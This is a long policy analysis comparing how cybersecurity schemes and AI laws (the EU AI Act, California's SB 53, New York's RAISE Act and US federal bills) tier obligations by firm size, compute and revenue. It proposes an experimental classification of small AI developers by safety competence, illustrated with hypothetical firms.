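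Formally, then, small contractors must still protect data as well as before. The SBA Office of Advocacy quotes the review's aim as relief "without degrading the protection of federal data". But protection will probably weaken when nobody checks it. The 2019 inspector general's report described what happened when the Pentagon mostly trusted its contractors. Fuentes and colleagues also cite industry reports that outside assessors had been finding breaches of export law that the firms had missed.

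Firms' own opinions are a poor guide to their compliance. *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind* (Kovacs, 2026) covers two industry surveys that found contractors increasingly sure of their compliance but less able to demonstrate it. The hair and beauty owner who rated her security highly had the same problem, but she did not risk a lawsuit over it.

### A firm can sometimes choose its tier

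Under PCI DSS, small merchants can reduce their duties by ceasing to handle card data. An online shop that sends customers to a payment company's page and never receives their card numbers can use one of the shortest questionnaires. A shop that stores card numbers on its own computers must use the longest, which has about eight times as many questions.

The number of card transactions a merchant handles affects who checks its security. Under the main card companies' rules, a merchant with over six million transactions a year on one card brand needs a formal assessment by a qualified assessor, who may be an outsider or an employee. Most small merchants fill in the questionnaire themselves. A bakery that stored its customers' card numbers would therefore face much the same questions as a supermarket chain that stored them, but its answers would get much less scrutiny.

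This arrangement works quite well when a firm lacks expertise. Even if nobody at the bakery understands encryption, it must still protect card numbers properly. It therefore has a strong incentive to hand them to a company that does understand encryption, which shortens its own list of duties because it has less to protect. The method works for the bakery because it can sell bread without holding card numbers, whereas Firm C couldn't do its research for the Pentagon without the technical data.

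### Size in EU law

NIS2 uses size much more directly. It generally covers medium-sized and large organisations in the sectors it lists and leaves out small firms and microenterprises. A waste-management company with 40 staff and a turnover of €8 million is normally outside the directive. If it grew to 60 staff, it would have to take measures in ten areas, including incident handling, backups, supply-chain security and staff training.

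The directive covers some firms of any size because of the harm their failure could cause. These include firms that run the domain name system (the internet's address book), firms that are their country's only provider of a service essential to society or the economy, and firms whose failure could seriously affect public safety or health. Even a five-person domain name company counts as an "essential" entity, which is supervised more closely than an "important" entity, the directive's other group. Authorities can inspect essential entities at any time, but usually act against important ones only after some sign that they have broken the rules. Both groups must cover the same ten areas.

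Of the four schemes, Article 21 of NIS2 comes closest to letting a weaker firm do less. It requires "appropriate and proportionate" measures, and whoever judges proportionality must consider the entity's size, its exposure to risk, and the likelihood and severity of incidents. The cost of the measures counts too. A company with 60 staff can therefore argue that it needs a simpler monitoring system than a national railway. But the measures must still provide security appropriate to the risks, and the article doesn't mention the skill of the staff.

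The European Commission's Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 sets detailed requirements for certain digital companies under NIS2. Good practice is to divide sensitive tasks between people so that, for example, nobody can both create an account and approve it. A very small company may not have enough people to do that. The regulation's preamble suggests that such a company could instead have managers watch these tasks more closely or keep more detailed logs. Any alternative must serve the same purpose.

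The Cyber Resilience Act has no general exemption for small manufacturers, and instead sets obligations by type of product. A two-person company that makes firewalls must have an outside body assess them, because customers rely on firewalls to protect their other systems, while a huge company that makes photo-editing software can assess its own product.

Micro and small firms get several concessions under the act:

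- They may use a simplified form for their technical documentation.
- Bodies that assess products must take smaller firms' needs into account when setting fees.
- Authorities can't fine them for missing the 24-hour deadline for an early warning about a serious incident or a vulnerability that attackers are exploiting.

The firm must still send the warning and meet all the security requirements for the product. This approach is similar to the AI Act's concessions on documentation and fines, and it makes sense for products, because an insecure baby monitor is no safer for the customer when its maker has only nine employees.

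### Laws that do ask less of small firms

Some compulsory rules outside these four do reduce the controls themselves. New York's cybersecurity regulation for banks, insurers and other financial firms exempts those with fewer than 20 staff from several requirements, including encryption, penetration testing (hiring people to try to break in) and appointing a chief information security officer. Low revenue or assets can also qualify a firm. Because the exemption depends on size rather than security expertise, a 12-person company founded by security experts gets it, while a 200-person insurer with one overworked technician probably doesn't.

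The US rule on the security of electronic health records, issued under a law known as HIPAA, goes a little further. A clinic or insurer choosing security measures must consider its own "size, complexity, and capabilities", as well as costs and risks. The word "capabilities" plausibly includes the competence of the staff. Even so, the organisation must reduce the risks to a reasonable level, so a lack of expertise doesn't excuse it. In January 2025 the US health department proposed removing much of this flexibility by making nearly all the detailed specifications mandatory.

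Some laws require less protection from small firms, and at least one treats a firm's abilities as relevant, but none of them has a tier for firms that are bad at security. One reason may be that such a tier would reward ignorance, since a firm that trained its staff would gain extra duties. Another is that regulators can count employees or identify a type of data much more easily than they can measure competence.

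### Two voluntary approaches

The CIS Controls do sort firms partly by competence. Their 153 safeguards fall into three Implementation Groups, each of which includes the one before. The first group has 56 safeguards and is for firms with little IT or security expertise, whose data is mostly not very sensitive. The second has 130 and is for firms that have people responsible for IT and hold sensitive information about their clients. The third has all 153 and is for firms that employ security specialists.

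These descriptions work well as long as a firm's expertise and the sensitivity of its data rise together. A small dental practice has medical records but no IT staff, so it fits the first group on expertise and the second on data. The Center for Internet Security advises everyone to start with the first group. That is sensible for the practice, but its patients' records will have less protection than they need until it gets more help. Under a voluntary scheme, the dentists can use their own judgement, but legislators writing a compulsory rule would have to decide which trait matters more.

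Texas has given the first group some legal effect. Since September 2025, a business with 20 to 99 staff that follows those 56 safeguards can avoid punitive damages if someone sues it over a data breach. A business with fewer than 20 staff needs only simpler measures, such as password policies and staff training, while one with 100 to 249 staff must follow a full security framework. Texas does expect more of larger firms, but the scheme is voluntary, and a firm that ignores it loses only a legal defence.

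Cyber Essentials requires the same five controls of every applicant, whatever its size: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user access and protection from malware. An assessor reviews the firm's answers to a questionnaire. Firms that want more assurance can pay for Cyber Essentials Plus, in which a technician tests the same controls. The fee rises with headcount. Requiring the same controls of every firm fits the finding by Lill and colleagues that small firms hardly ever described a basic control as unnecessary.

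### Do these schemes make small firms safer?

The best-known evidence comes from the *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), for which the UK government commissioned a survey of organisations that use the certification scheme, along with interviews. In the survey, 82% of certified organisations said they were confident that the controls protected them against common attacks. This shows that they value the scheme, but it is weaker evidence that the controls work, since people who have just paid for a certificate have some reason to believe in it.

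The government also cites insurance data in which organisations with the Cyber Essentials controls make 92% fewer claims. Claims are better evidence than opinions, but the data compare organisations that chose to adopt the controls with organisations that didn't. Only about 3% of British businesses reported following Cyber Essentials in the government's 2025 survey of security breaches, so the adopters are unusual.

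Suppose that 1,000 certified firms make four insurance claims in a year and 1,000 uncertified firms make 50. The certified firms make 92% fewer claims, but they may have had careful managers, good backups and a competent IT contractor before they sought certification. If the certified firms would have made ten claims without the scheme, it prevented six of them, or 60%. If they would have made only four anyway, it prevented none.

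Insurance itself could widen the gap. British organisations with a turnover under £20 million that certify their whole business can get £25,000 of cyber insurance with their certification, and some may forget they have it and never claim. Selection could also narrow the gap, because some firms get certified to win government contracts and may attract more attackers than average.

Careful management alone seems unlikely to explain a twelvefold difference in claim rates, so the controls probably prevent some attacks, though their true effect could be far below 92%. The government could get a much better estimate by offering small firms free certification through a lottery and comparing the winners with the losers a year later.

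There is even less evidence on CMMC's outcomes. The program had been in contracts for only eight months when the Pentagon suspended its second phase. Its costs are much better documented than any reduction in theft. The Pentagon then asked its contractors, among other things, whether self-assessments improve security in practice.

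## How do AI laws and bills now set duties for small developers?

Like the compulsory cybersecurity schemes, AI laws have no lighter tier for firms that lack expertise. The EU's AI Act sets duties mainly by the purpose of an AI system and simplifies compliance for smaller firms. American laws and bills on "frontier" AI, meaning the most advanced models, apply above a threshold of computing used to train a model and add duties for developers with more money. Most small developers never reach these thresholds, so a 12-person firm can have a long list of duties in Europe and none under the American frontier laws.

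### The AI Act starts with the purpose

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It classes other uses as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking and keeping products such as lifts safe. Firms that offer chatbots or image generators mostly have to make clear that the user is dealing with AI or that the content is artificial. Other AI systems face few duties under the act.

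Firm A's tool ranks job applicants, so it is high-risk. Firm A sells the tool under its own name, which makes it the "provider" even though the tool relies mostly on another company's model. The firm will have to manage the tool's risks, keep technical documentation, give employers clear instructions, make human oversight possible, and test the tool's accuracy and security. It will also need a quality-management system (written procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the product) and must report serious incidents.

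Some of these duties are lighter because of how Firm A works rather than its size. It doesn't train a model, so the act's rules on data quality probably apply only to the data it uses for testing. The act also lets providers of recruitment tools assess their own compliance, however big they are.

### Simpler forms, the same protection

A provider's technical documentation must cover how the provider built the system, how well it performs, where it fails and how the provider manages the risks. Under Article 11, the European Commission must draw up the simplified form for SMEs and SMCs, and outside assessors must accept it. The documentation must still show that the system meets the act's requirements. Firm A would still have to test the ranking, though it might describe the tests in two pages where a multinational would write fifty.

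Article 17 lists 13 things a quality-management system must include, from test procedures to a plan for who is accountable for what. Providers may scale these to their size but must keep the required level of protection. A large company might have separate departments for design, testing and compliance. At Firm A, one developer could test the tool and a founder could approve it, as long as this is rigorous enough to catch serious errors.

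Article 63 goes a little further and lets some firms comply with "certain elements" of the quality-management system in a simplified way. Until July 2026 it covered only microenterprises, so Firm A would have been too big. The European Parliament and Council extended it to all SMEs without partner or linked enterprises, which broadly means that no other company owns a quarter or more of the firm and the firm owns no such stake in another company. SMCs don't qualify. The Commission must identify the elements in guidelines "without affecting the level of protection", so the list is unlikely to be long.

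Fines differ by company size much more than duties do. Article 99 of the EU AI Act caps each fine at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for SMEs and whichever is higher for large companies. The caps are €15 million or 3% for most breaches by providers of high-risk systems, and €35 million or 7% for banned practices. Since July 2026, small mid-caps (SMCs) have also had the lower cap for ordinary breaches, but not for banned practices.

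| Example | Maximum for a breach of high-risk duties | Maximum for a banned practice |
|---|---|---|
| SME with a turnover of €5 million | €150,000 | €350,000 |
| SMC with a turnover of €100 million | €3 million | €35 million |
| Large company with a turnover of €1 billion | €30 million | €70 million |

The "cliff-edge" that the SMC category was supposed to remove therefore still exists for banned practices. An SME with a turnover of €45 million risks a fine of at most €3.15 million. If it hires its 250th employee and becomes an SMC, the maximum rises to €35 million. That may be deliberate, since the banned practices are the ones legislators consider worst. National authorities must consider a smaller firm's economic viability when they set the actual fine.

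### More time for everyone

The delay, which applies to firms of every size, may be the most valuable relief. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 but will now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Parliament and Council attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Late standards are especially hard on small firms, which rarely have the resources to work out for themselves what a vague legal requirement means in practice.

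The duties don't apply to a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. Firm A therefore has a reason to launch in November 2027 rather than January 2028. This exemption might not last long, because Firm A's tool depends on a large laboratory's model. Laboratories often replace their models, and switching to a new one could well count as a significant change. If Firm A sells a tool intended for public authorities, it must comply by August 2030 even if it changes nothing.

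### A ban with no exemption for small firms

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, as well as systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban covers a provider if the system is intended to make such material, or if anyone could foreseeably get it to do so without significant technical changes and the provider hasn't taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

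Developers of every size have to consider how people will misuse their models, including a two-person company that fine-tunes an open-weight image model. The regulation's preamble lists possible precautions, including cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. Precautions must be reasonable for the specific system, and they count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the misuse or make it sufficiently unlikely. When the preamble discusses what a provider must do after discovering misuse, it allows for the fact that a firm can't monitor how people use a model it has published. It makes no similar allowance for a firm that doesn't know how to build a filter.

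This is close to a pure hazard rule, which makes sense for this kind of harm because two people with a cheap "nudification" app can hurt thousands of victims. But the penalty is still tied to size. An app maker with a turnover of €200,000 could be fined at most €14,000, which some firms might treat as a business expense. Authorities can also take the app off the market, and criminal law may apply.

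### General-purpose models

The act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models. All developers of these models have some documentation and copyright duties, with exceptions for open-source models. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer of such a model must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect it from theft. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, based on what it can do or how widely people use it.

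Firms that modify such models mostly avoid a provider's duties. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission suggested treating a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Fine-tuning usually uses less than 1% of that computing, so Firm B would normally be far below the threshold.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the act, makes some allowance for small firms. An early draft had separate performance indicators for SMEs, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The final code, from July 2025, instead allows SMEs and SMCs to give less detail in their safety reports where their size and capacity require it, and to ask the EU's AI Office for help with some evaluation work. The reference to capacity is unusual, since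 most concessions in the act depend on size alone. However, these provisions apply only to models with systemic risk, which few small firms train.

The lower cap on fines for SMEs doesn't apply to developers of general-purpose models. Under Article 101, they can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A firm with a turnover of €5 million could therefore be fined up to €15 million for breaking the rules on models, 100 times the maximum for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. The Commission must keep the actual fine proportionate, but this is odd in an act with so many concessions for SMEs.

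### American states start with compute

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to anyone who uses more than 10²⁶ operations to train a foundation model (a broad model that people can adapt to many tasks). These "frontier developers" must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, with details such as its intended uses and any restrictions on use. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents.

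A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates have annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and send summaries to the state about the risks from using their models internally. The act's fines of up to $1 million per violation apply only to them.

Most small firms are far below the compute threshold, as a rough calculation shows. If a rented AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, before salaries and failed experiments. Firm A, B or C could not pay that from a turnover below €10 million. SB 53 therefore leaves out nearly all small developers, and its tiers only divide the remaining companies by revenue.

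New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025. IAPP's *The new frontier* explains that the act's definitions, duties and penalties at first differed markedly from California's, but that an amendment signed in March 2026 aligned the two laws. Developers must update their frameworks every year. They must also update them after materially changing a frontier model, then publish and justify the new version within 30 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come*.

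Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, compares the three states and describes a shared approach of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. AEI thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for asking large developers to write their own frameworks, but not for exempting a smaller company with an equally powerful model.

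### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the US Congress, has the most explicit tiers. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office sets out three tiers, and each higher tier includes the duties of the one below.

| Tier in the July bill | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
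|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly independent audit; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
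| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development, over three years | Pay a licensed outside organisation to assess continuously whether the company's precautions are good enough |

Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and that the bill covered only a handful of companies, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Even the bill's lowest tier is far above an ordinary small developer.

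The July bill would let a new Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a small company found a way to train a dangerous model with a tenth of the usual computing, Congress would probably have to pass another law to cover it.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that, unlike the July bill, the revision would not override stronger state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't formally joined it. The new version would set no binding federal safety standards. Their comparison doesn't cover the thresholds, so the figures in the table may have changed.

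### Two stricter bills

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a licensing system in which a developer needs approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would verify the models' safety. According to Schiff's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, the bill concerns the most advanced and most dangerous AI development, which suggests it would not cover firms like A, B and C.

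The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. The government could also limit how fast the capabilities of frontier models grow. Most of these measures would start only after 18 months.

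Hashim and colleagues give no compute or revenue threshold for either bill, so it is unclear whether a small company with a frontier model would get any concessions. The bills' main requirements concern the model, and requiring a licence to release a dangerous model would make little sense if low revenue exempted a company. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If that liability extended beyond frontier models, it could affect small developers more than anything else in the three bills.

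### Vast compute, no revenue

Thresholds based on revenue work badly for a company that has raised a lot of money but sells nothing. For example, a laboratory with 40 staff and $3 billion from investors could spend $2 billion on computing over three years and train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, yet have no revenue because it uses the model only for its own research.

Under California's act, this laboratory is a frontier developer but not a large one, so it needs no safety framework. Because it hasn't released the model, it doesn't have to publish a report on it. It must report critical safety incidents, but the act's fines don't apply to it. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, it would also stay in the lowest tier, because a company must exceed both the revenue and spending thresholds to move up. The government could still restrict the model in an emergency, since that power covers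 every frontier developer.

EU law could even class this laboratory as a small enterprise, regardless of how much money it holds, because it has fewer than 50 staff and no turnover. The laboratory could then ask to write a less detailed safety report under the Code of Practice, but its billions in cash would make it hard to argue that it lacks the capacity to write a full one.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed had a better test. It defined a large developer by its spending on computing for frontier models, with a threshold of $100 million, so the laboratory would have had the full set of duties. The later amendment replaced spending with revenue. Spending on computing is a much better sign of how powerful a company's models are. Revenue is easier to verify from a company's accounts and shows whether the company can pay for compliance out of its sales,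 but investors' money can pay for an auditor too.

### Should the line be 10²⁵?

In October 2026 a draft bill by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started a dispute over where to set the compute threshold. The draft treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The EU uses the same threshold for systemic risk, while California's is ten times higher. David Sacks, a technology investor whom President Trump chose as his AI adviser in late 2024, objected that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups. He thought some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

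Sacks has a point about cost. Under the same assumptions as before, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million, which many venture-backed start-ups could afford. The price of computing keeps falling, so a fixed threshold would cover more of them each year.

"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration if the bill counts only the computing that a company uses itself, because most AI start-ups build on other companies' models. A firm that fine-tuned a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, using 1% of the original computing, would use 10²³ operations, a hundredth of the limit. The objection would be much stronger if the bill added the original training to the fine-tuner's total, because a two-person firm could then exceed the limit with a few hours of fine-tuning. California's law avoids this problem by counting a company or person as a frontier developer only if the computing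 they have used or plan to use themselves is enough to reach the threshold.

The main argument for a lower line is that developers keep learning to do more with less computing. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the computing needed to bring a language model to a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A law with its line fixed at 10²⁶ would miss new models as capable as the ones it covers now.

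A high threshold can miss vulnerable models. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, whose models fell below California's threshold even though tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found them far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) than similar American models. A threshold of 10²⁵ might have missed them too, since the guide on artificialintelligenceact.eu lists DeepSeek-V3 among the models that probably fall below it.

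Whether the compute threshold should move up or down depends partly on what makes a model dangerous. If a model that can help someone build a weapon is dangerous whatever other tools exist, the threshold should fall as training becomes more efficient. If the danger depends on how much a model adds to the tools attackers already have, older capabilities matter less over time and the threshold can rise with the frontier. Sacks seems to assume the second view when he asks whether 10²⁵ is still the frontier. The first view seems more reasonable for biological weapons, because defences against them may not improve as fast as AI does. The second is more plausible for hacking, because defenders can use the same models to fix their software.

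Critics of SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that a fixed threshold would come to cover routine development while missing smaller models that became dangerous through efficient training, according to another Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis. SB 53 partly addresses these concerns by requiring California's technology department to report every year from 2027 on whether the definitions need updating. The people implementing the law will also have to decide which companies it should cover, according to *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues.

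### What sorts developers

| Law or bill | What brings a developer in | What adds duties | Allowance for smaller firms | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: systems | Offering an AI system | High-risk purpose | Simpler documents and procedures; lower maximum fines | Bans in force; high-risk duties from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Developing a model that can do many tasks | More than 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Less detailed safety reports under the voluntary code | In force |
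| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue above $500 million | No safety framework below the revenue line | In force |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | More than 10²⁶ operations | Revenue and spending on AI | No framework or audit in the lowest tier | Revised since July; not law |
| MONITOR Act | Developing an advanced model | Wish to release the model | None described | Introduced; not law |
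| SAFE AI Act | Developing a frontier model | Wish to release the model or use it internally | None described | Discussion draft |

New York and Illinois belong with California. None of the entries in the middle columns concerns the skill of a developer's staff.

In Europe, Firm A will have the full list of high-risk duties from December 2027, with shorter forms and a maximum fine of 3% of its turnover for most breaches. The American frontier laws don't apply to it, but other American rules still affect it. New York City, for example, requires employers who use automated hiring tools to get an independent bias audit, and those employers will expect Firm A to help.

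Firm B has very little to do under any of these laws. Its programming model has no high-risk purpose, and its fine-tuning uses too little computing power to make it the provider of a general-purpose model in Europe or a frontier developer in California. It would have more duties if it turned the model into a product, such as a chatbot. But none of these laws requires it to check whether its published model still refuses the dangerous requests that the original refused. This gap is important because the firm can't recall the model if the safeguards turn out to be broken.

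Firm C probably has the fewest duties. Predicting how proteins behave isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, and a specialised biology model isn't general-purpose. The act also excludes AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research, which may cover what the firm sells to drug companies. In the United States, its model falls far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Other laws, such as export controls, might restrict what it can share, but none of these AI laws would require it to test whether the model could help someone design a more dangerous virus.

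The American definitions make this especially strange. The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes help with making a biological weapon that kills or seriously injures at least 50 people, but only if a frontier model contributes to the harm. People worry about the same harm from Firm C's model, which the definition leaves out. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove at least as dangerous as the large ones the bill covered. A year later he signed a law that covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

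American policy briefly had a threshold for models like Firm C's. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models, but 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. By the earlier calculation, 10²³ operations would cost about $140,000, so a small firm could easily have reached the lower threshold.

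Concessions for small firms don't explain the gap. If the EU abolished all its concessions for SMEs, Firm A would have longer forms and higher potential fines, but Firm C's position would hardly change. Lowering the American compute threshold to 10²⁵ probably wouldn't bring Firm C under the rules either. To give it any safety duties, legislators would have to name the hazard itself, as the EU has done for intimate images.

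## What would a classification of small AI developers by safety competence look like?

AI laws pay little attention to a developer's safety competence, and a version of Shojaifar and Järvinen's method might fill that gap. The adaptation below is meant to test that idea. It isn't a published scheme, and nobody has tried it on real firms. It follows the original method as closely as possible, even where a better scheme would probably differ.

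### The six factors, translated

| Cybersecurity factor | AI counterpart | Possible values |
|---|---|---|
| Security business | Does the firm sell AI safety products or services, such as model testing? | Yes; no |
| Expertise | Does it have, or regularly consult, someone who can evaluate a model for dangerous behaviour? | Own experts; a safety lead inside or outside the firm; none |
| IT skill | Can staff build, modify and run AI systems, or get technical support? | Yes; none |
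| Threat awareness | Do staff and the chief executive know how the firm's AI could hurt people? | Yes; partial; none |
| Good practice | Do they know what a firm like theirs ought to do, and have they written it down? | Complete policy; partial; none |
| Awareness of change | Does the person in charge realise that test results go out of date? | Retests regularly; adopts a few practices; neither |

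The first factor applies to AI almost unchanged, since some companies sell model testing much as others sell security audits. Access to an expert also applies well. A security expert looks for ways into a firm's network, while an AI evaluator looks for harmful things that people could get a model to do, such as explaining how to grow a dangerous virus. But AI evaluators are probably less interchangeable. One security contractor can work for both a hairdresser and a dentist, because they use similar computers. An evaluator who is good at spotting unfair CV rankings may know nothing about virology, so the ideal expert for Firm A would be little use to Firm C.

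Awareness of change may matter even more in AI than in cybersecurity. If the laboratory updates its model, Firm A's rankings could shift overnight even though nobody at Firm A has changed the tool. The *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, would require developers of more advanced models to repeat their full evaluation at least every six months.

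It is easy to check whether a firm has a written safety policy, but harder to define a complete one, because that depends on the firm's product. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) identifies nine elements in the policies of 12 companies, such as protecting a model from theft and stating when to halt its development. Most of these would be useless to Firm A, which has no model of its own. It needs a page on how to test its rankings for bias.

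Threat awareness is a poor criterion to carry over from cybersecurity to AI safety because the victims are different. A hair salon owner who learns about phishing has a selfish reason to act, since she could lose her own money. The harm from AI products falls largely on people outside the firm, such as rejected job applicants, so a developer can fully understand the danger and still do nothing. Getting such a firm to act may take a lawsuit, or a customer who asks to see the test results.

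IT skill is the criterion that fits AI developers worst. In the original scheme, more skill is better. Machine-learning skill helps a firm test its model, but it also helps it build a more dangerous one. A "yes" in this row could therefore indicate more hazard as well as more competence.

### Five kinds of developer

The cybersecurity classes and their support programmes can be adapted for AI developers. Only the "capable" class is renamed, to "competent", to avoid confusion with what a model can do.

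| Class | An example | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned | A lettings company that sells a chatbot built by a freelancer who has since left | Persuasion; basic lessons on how models work and fail; an introduction to an evaluator and to similar firms |
| Unskilled | A tutoring app whose makers worry about harmful advice and have a few rules, but don't know how to test for it | Staff training; step-by-step instructions for standard tests; the same introductions |
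| Expert-connected | A medical-notes start-up that pays a consultant to test each release | Help finding and filling the gaps particular to its product |
| Competent | A voice-cloning company with its own testers, a full policy and regular retests | News of incidents and new jailbreaks; help adapting its safeguards |
| Provider | A company that sells model testing | The same as for competent firms |

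METR's template shows what step-by-step instructions might look like for an unskilled firm that trains general-purpose models. The firm begins with cheap, ready-made tests and fills in a cut-off score for each. One test has multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols, on which human experts score 79%. The cheap tests are enough if the model scores below every cut-off and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. Otherwise, the firm must do more thorough evaluations, adopt safeguards to match what it finds, and hire an outside organisation to audit it every year.

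A decent programmer could run the cheap tests without having designed one. But the template's suggested cut-offs for general ability are below the best scores of early 2024, which a good open-weight model from late 2026 would easily beat. Unless METR or the firm updated the cut-offs, Firm B would therefore need the thorough evaluations from the start, even if the cheap tests matched its staff's skills. So would Firm C, because it trains its model on biological data.

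### Where Firms A, B and C would go

Firm A fits the unskilled class fairly well. Suppose its founders have read about biased hiring software and have written rules for handling applicants' data, but nobody has checked whether the rankings are fair. Its web developers can connect the tool to the laboratory's model and ask the laboratory for technical support, which is enough for a "yes" on technical skill. The laboratory employs evaluators, but Firm A has no contact with them, so it isn't expert-connected. The prescribed instructions could include submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's age and comparing their ranks.

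Firm B matches none of the rows. It has excellent machine-learning engineers, but suppose none of them has evaluated a model for dangerous behaviour, thought much about misuse or written a safety policy. It would count as abandoned under the makeshift rules, like the web-design studio with no interest in security, and would get basic lessons on how models work, which its engineers probably already understand.

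Strong engineering and safety competence are separate traits, though engineers can pick up some safety skills quickly. Suppose Firm B sent the same 500 dangerous requests to the original model and to its fine-tuned version. If the original refused 480 and the fine-tuned version refused 350, the fine-tuning would have damaged the safeguards, and the firm could have learned this in an afternoon. The firm mainly needs someone to suggest the test and supply the requests. A good result wouldn't prove that the model was safe, because attackers can rephrase a request in hundreds of ways, and an experienced evaluator is better suited to anticipating them.

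Firm C also falls between classes. Its biologists may know more about dangerous proteins than most AI evaluators do. But if none of them has tested whether a stranger could misuse the model, and they have some awareness of the danger and a few rules left over from laboratory work, the firm is roughly unskilled. Hiring one biosecurity specialist could make this 12-person company expert-connected. If she resigned, it would drop back a class, though its model would be as dangerous as before.

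### Skilled developers with poor safety grades

Some much larger developers resemble Firm B. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine well-known AI companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. DeepSeek and the French company Mistral can train good models, but both got an F overall, and Mistral came last.

The grades, however, partly measure openness. The institute combined public documents with a survey, which neither DeepSeek nor Mistral returned. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing would probably get a worse grade than it deserves.

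A much broader count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, described in China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), has the same problem. SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine Chinese developers had released since 2021 and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results available by launch. The developers ranged from large firms such as Alibaba to start-ups such as StepFun, so the figures don't isolate small firms, and some developers may have tested privately. Still, a firm that downloads and fine-tunes one of these models will usually have no published safety result to compare its own version with.

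### Which smaller companies kept a promise made in Seoul?

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) allow a rough comparison between smaller and larger developers. Signatories voluntarily promised to publish a safety framework setting out when they would hold back a model. Sixteen organisations signed in May 2024. In February 2025, MLex (2025) reported that four more were joining: Nvidia, the American start-up Magic, and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI.

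By December 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Two of the 12 were smaller companies: Magic, which makes coding models, and Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses. Six smaller organisations had not published one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu (now called Z.ai) and the Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi.

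Two of the eight smaller signatories had kept the promise, compared with ten of the twelve corporations and leading laboratories. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related documents. The division into smaller and larger is rough, and most of the "smaller" organisations would be far too big to count as SMEs. Magic, with about two dozen staff in 2024, is the closest to the small developers discussed here.

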